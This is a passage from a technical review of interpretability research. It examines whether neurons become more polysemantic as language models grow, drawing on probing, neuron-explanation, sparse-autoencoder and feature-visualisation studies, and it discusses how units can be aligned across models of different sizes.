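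*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries that learn how long each feature tends to stay active across a text. The median duration generally increased with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten models. Larger models may use more features for long-range connections in a text, but the researchers have not tested this explanation. Because every dictionary was the same size, the result could reflect a change in the mix of features without any increase in their number.

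If each feature involves the same number of units in Llama 7B and 30B, the number of features a layer must represent (n) would have to be more than 63% larger in the 30B model for its average unit to be involved in more features. Meta trained the 30B model on more text, which may have given it more features to learn, but there is no known measurement of n for either model.

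## What neuron studies find as models grow

Researchers can examine neurons to test whether larger models mix features more, without having to count the features. If neurons become more polysemantic as models grow, a typical neuron in a large model should respond to more unrelated things than one in a small model of the same family. The main studies instead measure related quantities, such as how many neurons it takes to detect a feature or how well a short description predicts a neuron's activity. These quantities can change in opposite directions.

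### Features that need fewer neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how many neurons it takes to detect a given feature. For each feature, such as whether a passage is in French, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of MLP neurons. They limited each probe to k neurons and lowered k from 256 to 1. If a probe can still detect the feature with very few neurons, the model represents that feature sparsely. The study covered more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

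On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend varied with the type of feature. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people more sparsely. Sparsity hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and the smallest models had the sparsest representations of some of the simplest properties of the text.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes that could produce this pattern. In the first, models learn the most useful features first, so a rarer feature gets its own neuron only in a large enough model. In the second, several neurons in a larger model each detect part of what one neuron detects in a smaller model. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalised for emphasis online. A probe for capital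 letters then needs more neurons in the larger model, although each neuron is more specific.

The average trend is some evidence, though not strong, that neurons don't become more mixed as models grow. The smallest model has about 12,000 MLP neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the probe has over 40 times as many to choose from. The best match among more neurons would tend to be better even if the typical neuron were just as mixed.

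A neuron can also pass the test for one feature while responding to others. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 at detecting the titles of scientific papers in the probe's test data. On a wider sample of text, less than half of its activations were on those titles, and the rest were on section titles.

For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either half alone. They found many, but these neurons were clearly polysemantic, since they also responded to a wide range of unrelated phrases. In Pythia 1B, the summed activations of three such neurons in the same layer separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly. Patterns in the weights suggest that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest. Badger's results for Llama 30B show the opposite order,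 clean at block 4 and mixed at block 32, although Badger studied residual coordinates rather than neurons.

### Neurons with fewer triggers

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) compared Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each MLP neuron is either active or exactly zero. For every neuron, they counted how many different tokens were needed to account for at least 95% of its activations.

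In the first half of the network, neurons in larger models responded to fewer different tokens. In the largest models, a substantial share responded to only one to five. Some of these are token detectors, which activate almost every time one of their tokens appears and almost never otherwise. One responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space. The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million MLP neurons. Results for pairs and triples of tokens were similar, with a wider gap between small and large models. The 350M model did not fit the pattern.

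Larger models also had more "dead" neurons, which stayed inactive throughout more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, where the remaining neurons activated less often in larger models.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited set of word-level patterns, so a larger model has enough neurons to dedicate some to single patterns. They suggest that later layers handle finer shades of meaning, which may far outnumber the neurons at any model size. Feature load would then fall with size in early layers and stay high in later ones. The trigger counts support the explanation for early layers, but the explanation for later layers remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not count triggers there and block 32 of Llama 30B is just past the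 middle.

The dedicated neurons in OPT's early layers can be reconciled with the heavy superposition in Pythia's. Token detectors are a tiny minority of neurons, and OPT's largest models are about ten times the size of the largest model in the Pythia study. The studies also looked at different features, single tokens in OPT and compound words in Pythia. There are far more possible compound words than tokens, so a layer could have detectors for many single tokens and still have to share neurons among phrases.

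Dead neurons could also affect feature visualisation. If no ordinary text activates a neuron, a search can activate it only with unusual text. A ReLU neuron has a gradient of zero while it is inactive, so gradient ascent on its activation cannot begin from there. A random sample of early neurons from OPT 66B could therefore yield more gibberish than a sample from OPT 125M, even if the active neurons were less polysemantic. Llama uses a different nonlinear function, so its share of dead neurons may differ.

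### Why explanation scores fall

Automatic explanations give the most direct support for the idea that neurons mix more features in larger models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. A second model then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The team reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8.

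The team also had GPT-4 explain neurons in models of different sizes. The explanations' scores "plummet" as the explained model grows, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes on the work (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). Polysemanticity could cause this, because one short explanation cannot cover all the unrelated things that a polysemantic neuron responds to.

However, GPT-4 explained neurons in smaller and larger models using the same instructions, so a low score may mean only that it did not find a good explanation. Its explanations were worse than human ones, and scores rose with more capable explainers. Some neurons may also represent a single concept that people have no word for.

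Scores also fell in later layers, and OpenAI suggests that this may be why the method works poorly on larger models. Part of the decline with size could therefore be due to depth, as in the Llama experiment.

The choice of nonlinear function matters as well, since OpenAI obtained higher scores by changing it. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried a function called SoLU:

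SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each value entering a layer's neurons by its softmax, which is close to 1 for a value that stands out and close to 0 for the rest, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. People who looked at the dataset examples found a clear theme for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with about 35% in ordinary ones. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features easier to see by hiding others. Comparisons between model sizes should therefore keep the activation function the same, which rules out simply comparing GPT-2 with Llama.

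### Explanations that score well but fail

A high score does not guarantee that a neuron responds to only one concept either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8. It tested each explanation on sentences containing words that fitted the explanation and on sentences containing words that had activated the neuron.

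On average, only 64% of the words that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was activated by "Wednesday" in one sentence but not by "Thursday" in another. It was also activated by a word in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. For example, if a neuron responds only to "2000", the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong but can still get a perfect score, because "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random passages.

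Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as their explanations imply. One test gives the model "The year after 2023 is" and replaces a neuron's value with the value it has when the prompt contains a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the model's answer should change to match. They found little or no evidence that the neurons played this causal role.

The audit covers only one model, so it cannot show a trend with size. It shows that even the neurons with the best explanations often have triggers that the explanations leave out. It also weakens the evidence for the trend that Bills and colleagues found, because the original scores correlated at −0.1 with the audit's results. That correlation was measured only on neurons at the top of the score range, so the scores may still separate good explanations from very bad ones.

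### Better explanations of a larger model

The research organisation Transluce obtained much higher scores on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model over five times the size of GPT-2 XL. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described all 458,752 of the model's MLP neurons. On a sample of neurons that people had also described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human descriptions scored 0.55.

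Much of the improvement came from writing many descriptions for each neuron and keeping the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The lowest-scoring description was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", while the highest-scoring one was about the word fragment "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB". If the researchers had written only one description, they could easily have concluded that this neuron had no clear meaning.

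Bills and colleagues' neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL averaged 0.147, but the two projects' results are not directly comparable because Transluce also trained a new model to predict the activations and used different passages. Still, Transluce's 0.61 on the larger model makes it hard to treat the earlier decline as a fixed property of large models. To find out whether size matters, researchers would have to run Transluce's method on several models from one family.

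Transluce also had to describe each neuron twice. In Llama 3.1, a neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

where z is the vector that the MLP reads from the residual stream, w₁ and w₂ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the neuron can be strongly active in either direction. One neuron had its most negative values on passages about the Pacific north-west of the United States, and its most positive values on passages with phrases such as "eastern" and "east coast". Feature visualisation that searches only for the highest activation would miss half of what this neuron does.

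High scores do not rule out polysemanticity in these neurons. The test passages for each neuron were the 20 with the highest activations and five random ones, so a description could score well and still miss text that activates the neuron more weakly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some model behaviours depend on these weaker activations.

### Several descriptions for each neuron

More recent methods no longer assume that a neuron has one meaning. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, including some well below the maximum. They convert each passage into a vector that represents its meaning and sort the vectors into five groups. A language model then writes a description of each group. The more the five descriptions differ, the higher the neuron's polysemanticity score.

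One example in the PRISM paper is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which earlier researchers had labelled "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, as well as indefinite articles ("a" and "an").

PRISM always makes five groups, so it can't count a neuron's concepts. Even a neuron with a single theme gets five descriptions, and only their similarity shows that they belong together. A neuron that responds only to the word form "bank" would also look polysemantic in PRISM's results.

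Kopf and colleagues applied the method to MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To test a description, they had a language model write ten passages that fit it, then measured how often these activated the neuron more than unrelated passages did. A useless description would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1:

| Measure | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
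| Best of the five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The larger model scores lower, and its average description is barely better than chance. This is consistent with neurons becoming more mixed as models grow, but other differences between the models could also explain it. PRISM uses only positive activations, which leaves out half the behaviour of a Llama neuron. It also selects passages by their average activation over 512 tokens, so it can miss neurons that respond strongly to a single word. Both models may have such neurons, but the method could affect the two models differently.

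Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, do estimate the number of concepts per neuron. One language model writes a long list of everything that the top passages might have in common, and a second breaks it into single conditions, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. A clustering step then merges conditions that mean much the same. These are the average counts per neuron:

| Model | Layers tested | Average number of concepts in each |
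|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.48, 2.49, 2.22, 2.32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.29, 2.37, 2.26, 2.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 5.05, 5.53, 4.70, 4.48 |

Llama, the largest of the three models, has about twice as many concepts per neuron as the other two. But Qwen3 4B has nearly the same counts as the smaller Gemma 2 2B, so the counts in the table do not rise steadily with model size. The models also come from different companies, which trained them on different text, and any of these differences could explain Llama's higher counts.

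Comparing layers within one model is more controlled than comparing models, because everything else about the model stays the same. Liu, Miao and colleagues write that neurons become more polysemantic in deeper layers, but their counts for Llama fall from 5.53 in layer 10 to 4.48 in layer 31, and the other two models show no clear trend. If these counts are reliable, polysemantic MLP neurons do not explain why visualisations would become more mixed with depth.

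### Neurons that recur across models

Some neurons in one model behave much like neurons in another. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tracks these "Rosetta neurons" in language and vision models from 80 million to 30 billion parameters. Larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of all neurons. Their number follows a power law with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.8, for example, a model with ten times as many neurons would have 6.3 times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share would fall by 37%.

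The researchers present Rosetta neurons as a shared, interpretable part of large models, and they link the slower growth in their number to the limited capacity of neurons. A neuron picked at random from a larger model is less likely to be a Rosetta neuron, so the average neuron could be harder to interpret even as the total number of interpretable neurons rises. But a neuron with no counterpart in other models may still have a single meaning, so a falling share of Rosetta neurons is only indirect evidence of more mixing.

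A neuron's several meanings also matter less if only one of them is relevant to the task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits, the sets of units that cause a particular output, and found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of dictionary features. About 100 neurons were enough for a subject-verb agreement task.

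The result corrects the older view that neurons are too mixed to be useful for this work, but it does not show that the 100 neurons are monosemantic. A neuron could respond to verbs, Korean text and web addresses, and still have one clear role in a sentence without any Korean or web addresses. Feature visualisation is not limited to a single sentence, so its search can use any trigger from any kind of text.

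None of these studies counts the meanings of individual neurons in a model with 70 billion parameters or more. Ait Hou and Hwa included Llama 2 70B but did not estimate how many concepts each neuron represents. The largest model with detailed counts of neurons' triggers is still OPT 66B, from 2022, and those counts cover only the first half of the network.

### Human tests on vision models

In computer vision, researchers have compared feature visualisations between models directly. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether units in larger models are easier to interpret, as they might be because larger models have more units to share among their features. They compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

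The researchers showed each participant 18 reference images for a unit, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either real photographs or feature visualisations. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

With real photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor more training images led to better results. Two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. But the differences between models were small and mostly not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show a clear gain or loss with size.

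Feature visualisations helped people less than photographs did for every model on which the researchers tested both. The visualisations also became less helpful as the models classified images more accurately, while the photographs stayed about as helpful as before. If the units had become more mixed, both should have become less helpful. Only the visualisations did, which suggests that the optimisation that generates them worked less well on the newer models.

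Zimmermann and colleagues took precautions against this. Researchers had developed the usual search settings for GoogLeNet, so the team adjusted the number of steps and the strength of one regulariser for each model so that the images would activate their units to a comparable degree. They could not adjust every setting, and they left out visualisations for the vision transformers because they knew of no accepted method. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples gave significantly more helpful visualisations than the ordinary version of the same size, which also points to the search as a factor.

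These models are tiny compared with Llama 30B, and the largest has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. The study's design is still useful for language models. Researchers could show people either optimised strings or dataset examples and test whether only the strings become less helpful as models grow.

### Very large residual coordinates

All the language model studies above concern MLP neurons, whereas Badger visualised residual coordinates. The best-known change in residual coordinates as models grow is the spread of outliers. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) studied these outliers in *LLM.int8()*, a paper on storing a model's numbers with less precision. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of token positions.

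Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected positions from 35% to 75%. The outliers were in only about six coordinates, but setting these to zero made the model's predictions far worse. The increase looked sudden when Dettmers and colleagues ordered the models by size, but gradual when they ordered them by how well they predicted text.

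Elhage, Lasenby and Olah later found outlier coordinates in a model with only 200 million parameters, so they are not unique to large models. Even a strict threshold at 6.7 billion parameters could not explain a difference between the Llama models, because the smallest is already about that size.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues examined the most extreme values more closely. In Llama 2 7B, a few entries of the residual stream exceed 1,000 in magnitude, while a typical entry is about 0.2. These massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, mainly at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They arise in the early blocks and remain until near the end of the model.

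The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero, the model stopped working, but replacing them with their average values left its performance unchanged. They concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases and are closely connected with attention, which tends to concentrate on the same tokens. The study changed how researchers interpret very large values, because massive activations are not strong responses to a concept. They also differ from the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues described, which occur at most positions.

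If a search targeted one of these coordinates, the outlier values could dominate the result. At the first position, the value is huge almost regardless of the token, so it would give the search little basis for choosing between tokens. At later positions, the search might return full stops and line breaks. But Badger is unlikely to have chosen such a coordinate. If six of the 6,656 coordinates in Llama 30B were outliers, the chance that three random choices would include at least one is about 0.3%.

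A massive activation could also affect the search for an ordinary coordinate, because layer normalisation rescales the whole vector. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of magnitude 0.2, so its length is about 13. If one entry rises to 2,000, the length rises to about 2,000, and the rescaling makes every other entry over 100 times smaller than it would otherwise be. Later attention layers and MLPs then receive almost the same input at that position, whatever the token is.

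The direct push from the starting embedding still reaches the target coordinate. It should therefore matter more than usual at a position with a massive activation, and the search should return the same word there as it does at block 1. Two of the three mixed strings from Llama 30B fit this prediction, since only their first token is the expected word, but the third does not.

This explanation is speculative, because Badger did not report activation sizes, and optimised vectors may not produce massive activations as real tokens do. Researchers could test it simply by putting a fixed start token before the five positions, so that the massive activation falls on a token that the search cannot change. If massive activations caused the difference between the first position and the rest, the expected word should then disappear from the first position too.

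## Whether separated features give cleaner visualisations

If a unit's optimised input is mixed because several features share the unit, optimising for one of those features alone should return a coherent input. The model, layer and search method can stay the same, so only the target changes. The announcement of EPO, *Fluent dreaming for language models AI interpretability*, predicted that polysemanticity would make optimised prompts hard to interpret and expressed interest in trying the method on dictionary features.

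A coherent result would be evidence that the unit mixes features, but not that superposition is the reason, because a misaligned basis would give the same result.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector x of one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of their one-block model. The first step, the encoder, calculates how active each dictionary feature is:

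f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The second step, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are matrices, b_e and b_d are lists of offsets, and column i of W_d is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

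The three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why the penalty is necessary. Equal amounts of the three cancel out, so the activations (t, 0, 0) and (t + c, c, c) produce the same vector. The penalty is λt for the first and λ(t + 3c) for the second, so the version with one active feature has the lower loss. The loss does not measure whether a feature makes sense to people or whether the model uses it.

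Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. When they replaced the neurons' activations with that dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%.

An autoencoder cannot separate some mixtures. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model has to split its probability among three tokens whenever A is absent, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours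 the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition. An autoencoder could not separate A from B, because the neuron has the same value for both.

### Dictionary features compared with neurons

One dictionary feature in the one-block model responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

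To compare typical features and neurons, one of the researchers scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that he could not suggest what the neuron responded to. This was a small sample with a single judge, but an automated test also favoured the features. Anthropic's model Claude was given only an explanation of a feature or neuron and had to identify the tokens that the feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

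Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in much larger models. In the "fuzzing" test, a judge model reads an explanation, sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether those tokens activate the feature or neuron. In the "detection" test, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates it. These are the median scores:

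| Explained units or features | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 dictionary features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 dictionary features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For neurons, the test counted only the 32 most active on each token, which improved their scores slightly. Explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B still scored barely better than random explanations. Choi and colleagues got better results for the instruction-tuned version of this model, but these came mainly from passages with the highest activations, whereas Paulo and colleagues sampled evenly from weak to strong activations.

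This difference matters for feature visualisation, which targets only the strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their top dataset examples. The gap between neurons and dictionary features could therefore be smaller in optimised inputs than in these scores.

Dictionary features are not perfectly separated either. Bricken and colleagues suspect that some polysemanticity remains at low activations. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin argues that autoencoders consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity, and proposes that networks use the same dimensions to encode both the features and how they combine.

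### Optimising inputs for dictionary features

In 2024, researchers applied EPO to dictionary features in the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 1 2B. They first targeted a layer 10 feature in GPT-2 that responds to text about legalisation. The first run produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the feature more strongly than anything in 3 million tokens of real text.

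In layer 12 of Gemma, the researchers chose more than a dozen features they expected to be interesting, and also published results for 400 random ones. The prompts mostly matched what the dataset examples suggested. For example, a feature for antonyms was active on the "and" in "left and right". The researchers did not measure how often the prompts and examples matched. Cardoso and colleagues describe the prompts as moderately interpretable.

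The failures took several forms:

- For a feature that responds to "quite", some of the strongest prompts were hard to read and mostly repeated the word.
- The researchers thought that one feature represented prohibitions, but its prompts were mostly about meetings.
- The prompts for some features contained obscenities and made no sense.
- Some features depended on only the last few tokens, so the rest of the prompt was not informative.

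The researchers also tried to activate two features at once, the one for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman. This amounts to an artificial polysemantic unit whose two meanings are known in advance. EPO could not do it with a reasonable fluency penalty, so they made the penalty very weak. They tried adding the two activations, a and b, but settled on a score that, apart from a small offset, is

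(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

This score is 1,024 if both activations are 1, but only 2 if one is 2 and the other is 0. A plain sum would be 2 in both cases. They chose the formula to keep the search from maximising one feature at the expense of the other. Using this score, EPO found prompts that activated both features strongly, though neither reached its maximum. The result fits the earlier calculation that a unit with two meanings gives a mixed input only if something rewards the combination.

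Later studies tested more features. Graham and colleagues assembled 205 from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and classified them by how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. A feature for a single word and a feature for the French language could both have a single meaning, but only the French feature should give a string of many different words, so a varied string is not necessarily a mixed one. Graham and colleagues describe dictionary features as more precise targets than neurons, but their benchmark does not include neurons.

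Cardoso and colleagues describe how a search can return a misleadingly simple string. They measure a feature's activation at the last token. If the feature responds only to the word "foo", a search that can add tokens only at the end will tend to produce "foo foo foo". A better prompt might contain "foo" once, after a context that makes the feature respond more strongly. Their method avoids this problem because it can also insert tokens in the middle.

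The best evidence that separated features give coherent inputs is that people could interpret most of the strongest strings. But the same search was not run on neurons in the same layers, so the ratings do not show that separation made the strings clearer.

### Features that seem never to activate

Like many early neurons in OPT, some dictionary features seem to be "dead". Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found inputs for many of them by looking at what they do to the model's output. Their first method multiplies the feature's direction v by the unembedding matrix W_U:

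w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

The tokens with the highest scores in w are the ones the feature promotes. The second method raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model can turn either list into a description of the feature.

The researchers sampled 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each, they tested 150 sentences that a language model had written to fit the descriptions, and 1,450 random combinations of the listed tokens. In the residual stream, 62% of the features activated on at least one of these inputs, but only 9.1% did in the MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

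Features that look dead may therefore activate on text that the dataset lacks. But the method counted any activation, however weak, as a success, and a single token at the start of a text is an unusual context. It shows that some input activates the feature, but not what the feature normally responds to. That input could still be a starting point for a gradient search.

A feature's effect on the output can also differ from what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". They compared input-based and output-based descriptions for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both of their tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%.

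Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. An input optimised to activate this feature could look mixed even though the feature has one clear effect. A mixed visualisation therefore does not prove that the autoencoder failed to separate the feature from others.

### Autoencoders on untrained models

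The main objection to the evidence from dictionary features is that autoencoders also find apparently interpretable features in models that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, one with all weights randomised, and one with all weights randomised except the trained embeddings and unembeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model random vectors, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

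Each autoencoder was trained on the residual stream and had 64 times as many features as the stream has coordinates, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder. The fuzzing test scored these explanations by AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random models was wider at smaller model sizes.

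The features themselves were different. Many features of the random models responded to a single token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "Stark" (in "Starkville" as well as "Tony Stark"). Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t. H is zero if all the activation is on one token, and rises as it spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as the features became more abstract. The random models had lower entropy, and their features did not become more complex with depth.

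Random weights can preserve structure in the text. Suppose the input vector is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where z gives the strength of each feature and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which combines the same features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect explains their results.

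A successful search on the "tasks" feature of a random model should return a string centred on the word "tasks". That string would look clean even though the model had not learned what the word means. Clean optimised inputs are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found features the model learned, especially if each string repeats one word.

Heap and colleagues recommend treating the usual scores as useful but insufficient, routinely testing random models as a baseline, and developing measures of how abstract a feature is. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

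Other studies partly answer the objection. Bricken and colleagues had trained an autoencoder on a version of their one-block model with shuffled weights. The autoencoder found many single-token features, but the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with the wider gap in their own small models. They also cite a study of chess-playing models, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, but they caution that useful chess concepts may not be rare in the way that many concepts in text are.

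Testing a feature's effect on the output may be a better safeguard. Paulo and colleagues changed a feature's activation and measured how well an explanation fitted the text that the model then produced. Features from trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than those from an autoencoder with random weights. However, both kinds of autoencoder were attached to the same trained model, so the result does not address the objection about untrained models.

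### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have optimised inputs for both neurons and dictionary features in models of several sizes. Thompson and colleagues visualised neurons in Pythia 12B, while the later studies visualised dictionary features in other models. A direct comparison could have any of these results:

| Change as models grow | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neurons give more mixed strings, and dictionary features stay coherent | neurons mix more features |
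| Both give more mixed strings | the search works less well, or neurons mix more features and the dictionaries separate them less well |
| Both stay coherent | any extra mixing does not affect the strongest inputs |
| Only dictionary features give more mixed strings | the dictionaries separate features less well |

The first result would be the strongest evidence for the polysemanticity explanation. It would be more convincing if the dictionary features stayed coherent without just repeating single tokens, since random models can have single-token features too.

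A smaller version of the test would be enough to begin with for the Llama experiment. Researchers could train an autoencoder on the residual stream at block 32 of Llama 30B and run Badger's search on the autoencoder's features. If the strings still ended in "ason current", the search would be the likely cause. If the strings became coherent, the original coordinates probably mix features, as expected of residual coordinates at any model size.

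## How to compare visualisations between model sizes

Badger compared the Llama models by raising coordinate 2000 in each. This makes sense only if coordinate 2000 has the same role in every model, and nothing in a transformer's design guarantees that. For a fair comparison, researchers must either match each unit to its counterpart in the other models or compare random samples of units without pairing them.

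### Why unit numbers do not carry over

Suppose an MLP receives two numbers, k for evidence that the text is Korean and c for evidence that it is computer code. Model A has these two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(k), h₂ = ReLU(c), output = 3h₁ + 5h₂

Model B has the same neurons in the opposite order, and their output weights have moved with them:

h₁ = ReLU(c), h₂ = ReLU(k), output = 5h₁ + 3h₂

If k = 2 and c = 1, the neurons hold 2 and 1 in model A and 1 and 2 in model B, and both models output 11. They give the same output for every other input too, but a search on neuron 1 would return Korean text for model A and code for model B. A layer with n neurons has n! equivalent orders, and training is no more likely to produce one than another.

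Llama's MLP neurons can also be rescaled, because each activation is a product, SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) points out that multiplying w₂ by any nonzero number s and dividing the neuron's output weights by s leaves the MLP's output unchanged. If s is 10, every activation becomes ten times as large. If s is −1, every activation changes sign, so a search for the maximum finds what was previously the minimum. Raw activations are therefore not comparable between models, and a search should cover both the maximum and the minimum.

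For residual coordinates, the amount of freedom depends on the normalisation layer's weights. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by its own weight. Rotating the vector does not change the root mean square, but the weights would then act on the wrong quantities. The solution is to move them into the next matrix, W. If γ is the list of weights and x is a row vector,

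RMSNorm_γ(x) W = RMSNorm(x) diag(γ) W

where RMSNorm without a subscript has no weights. After this change, any rotation of the residual stream leaves the model's output the same, provided that the matrices that read from and write to the stream rotate with it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, a 2025 paper, notes that rotation symmetry also makes it possible to widen such layers without changing their outputs, and so to align models of different widths.

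Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the weights stay where they are, the coordinates can only change order and sign, unless two of them have identical weights in every normalisation layer. No two coordinates did in the five public models that Sweeney checked. Coordinate 17 in one model could still be minus coordinate 203 in another.

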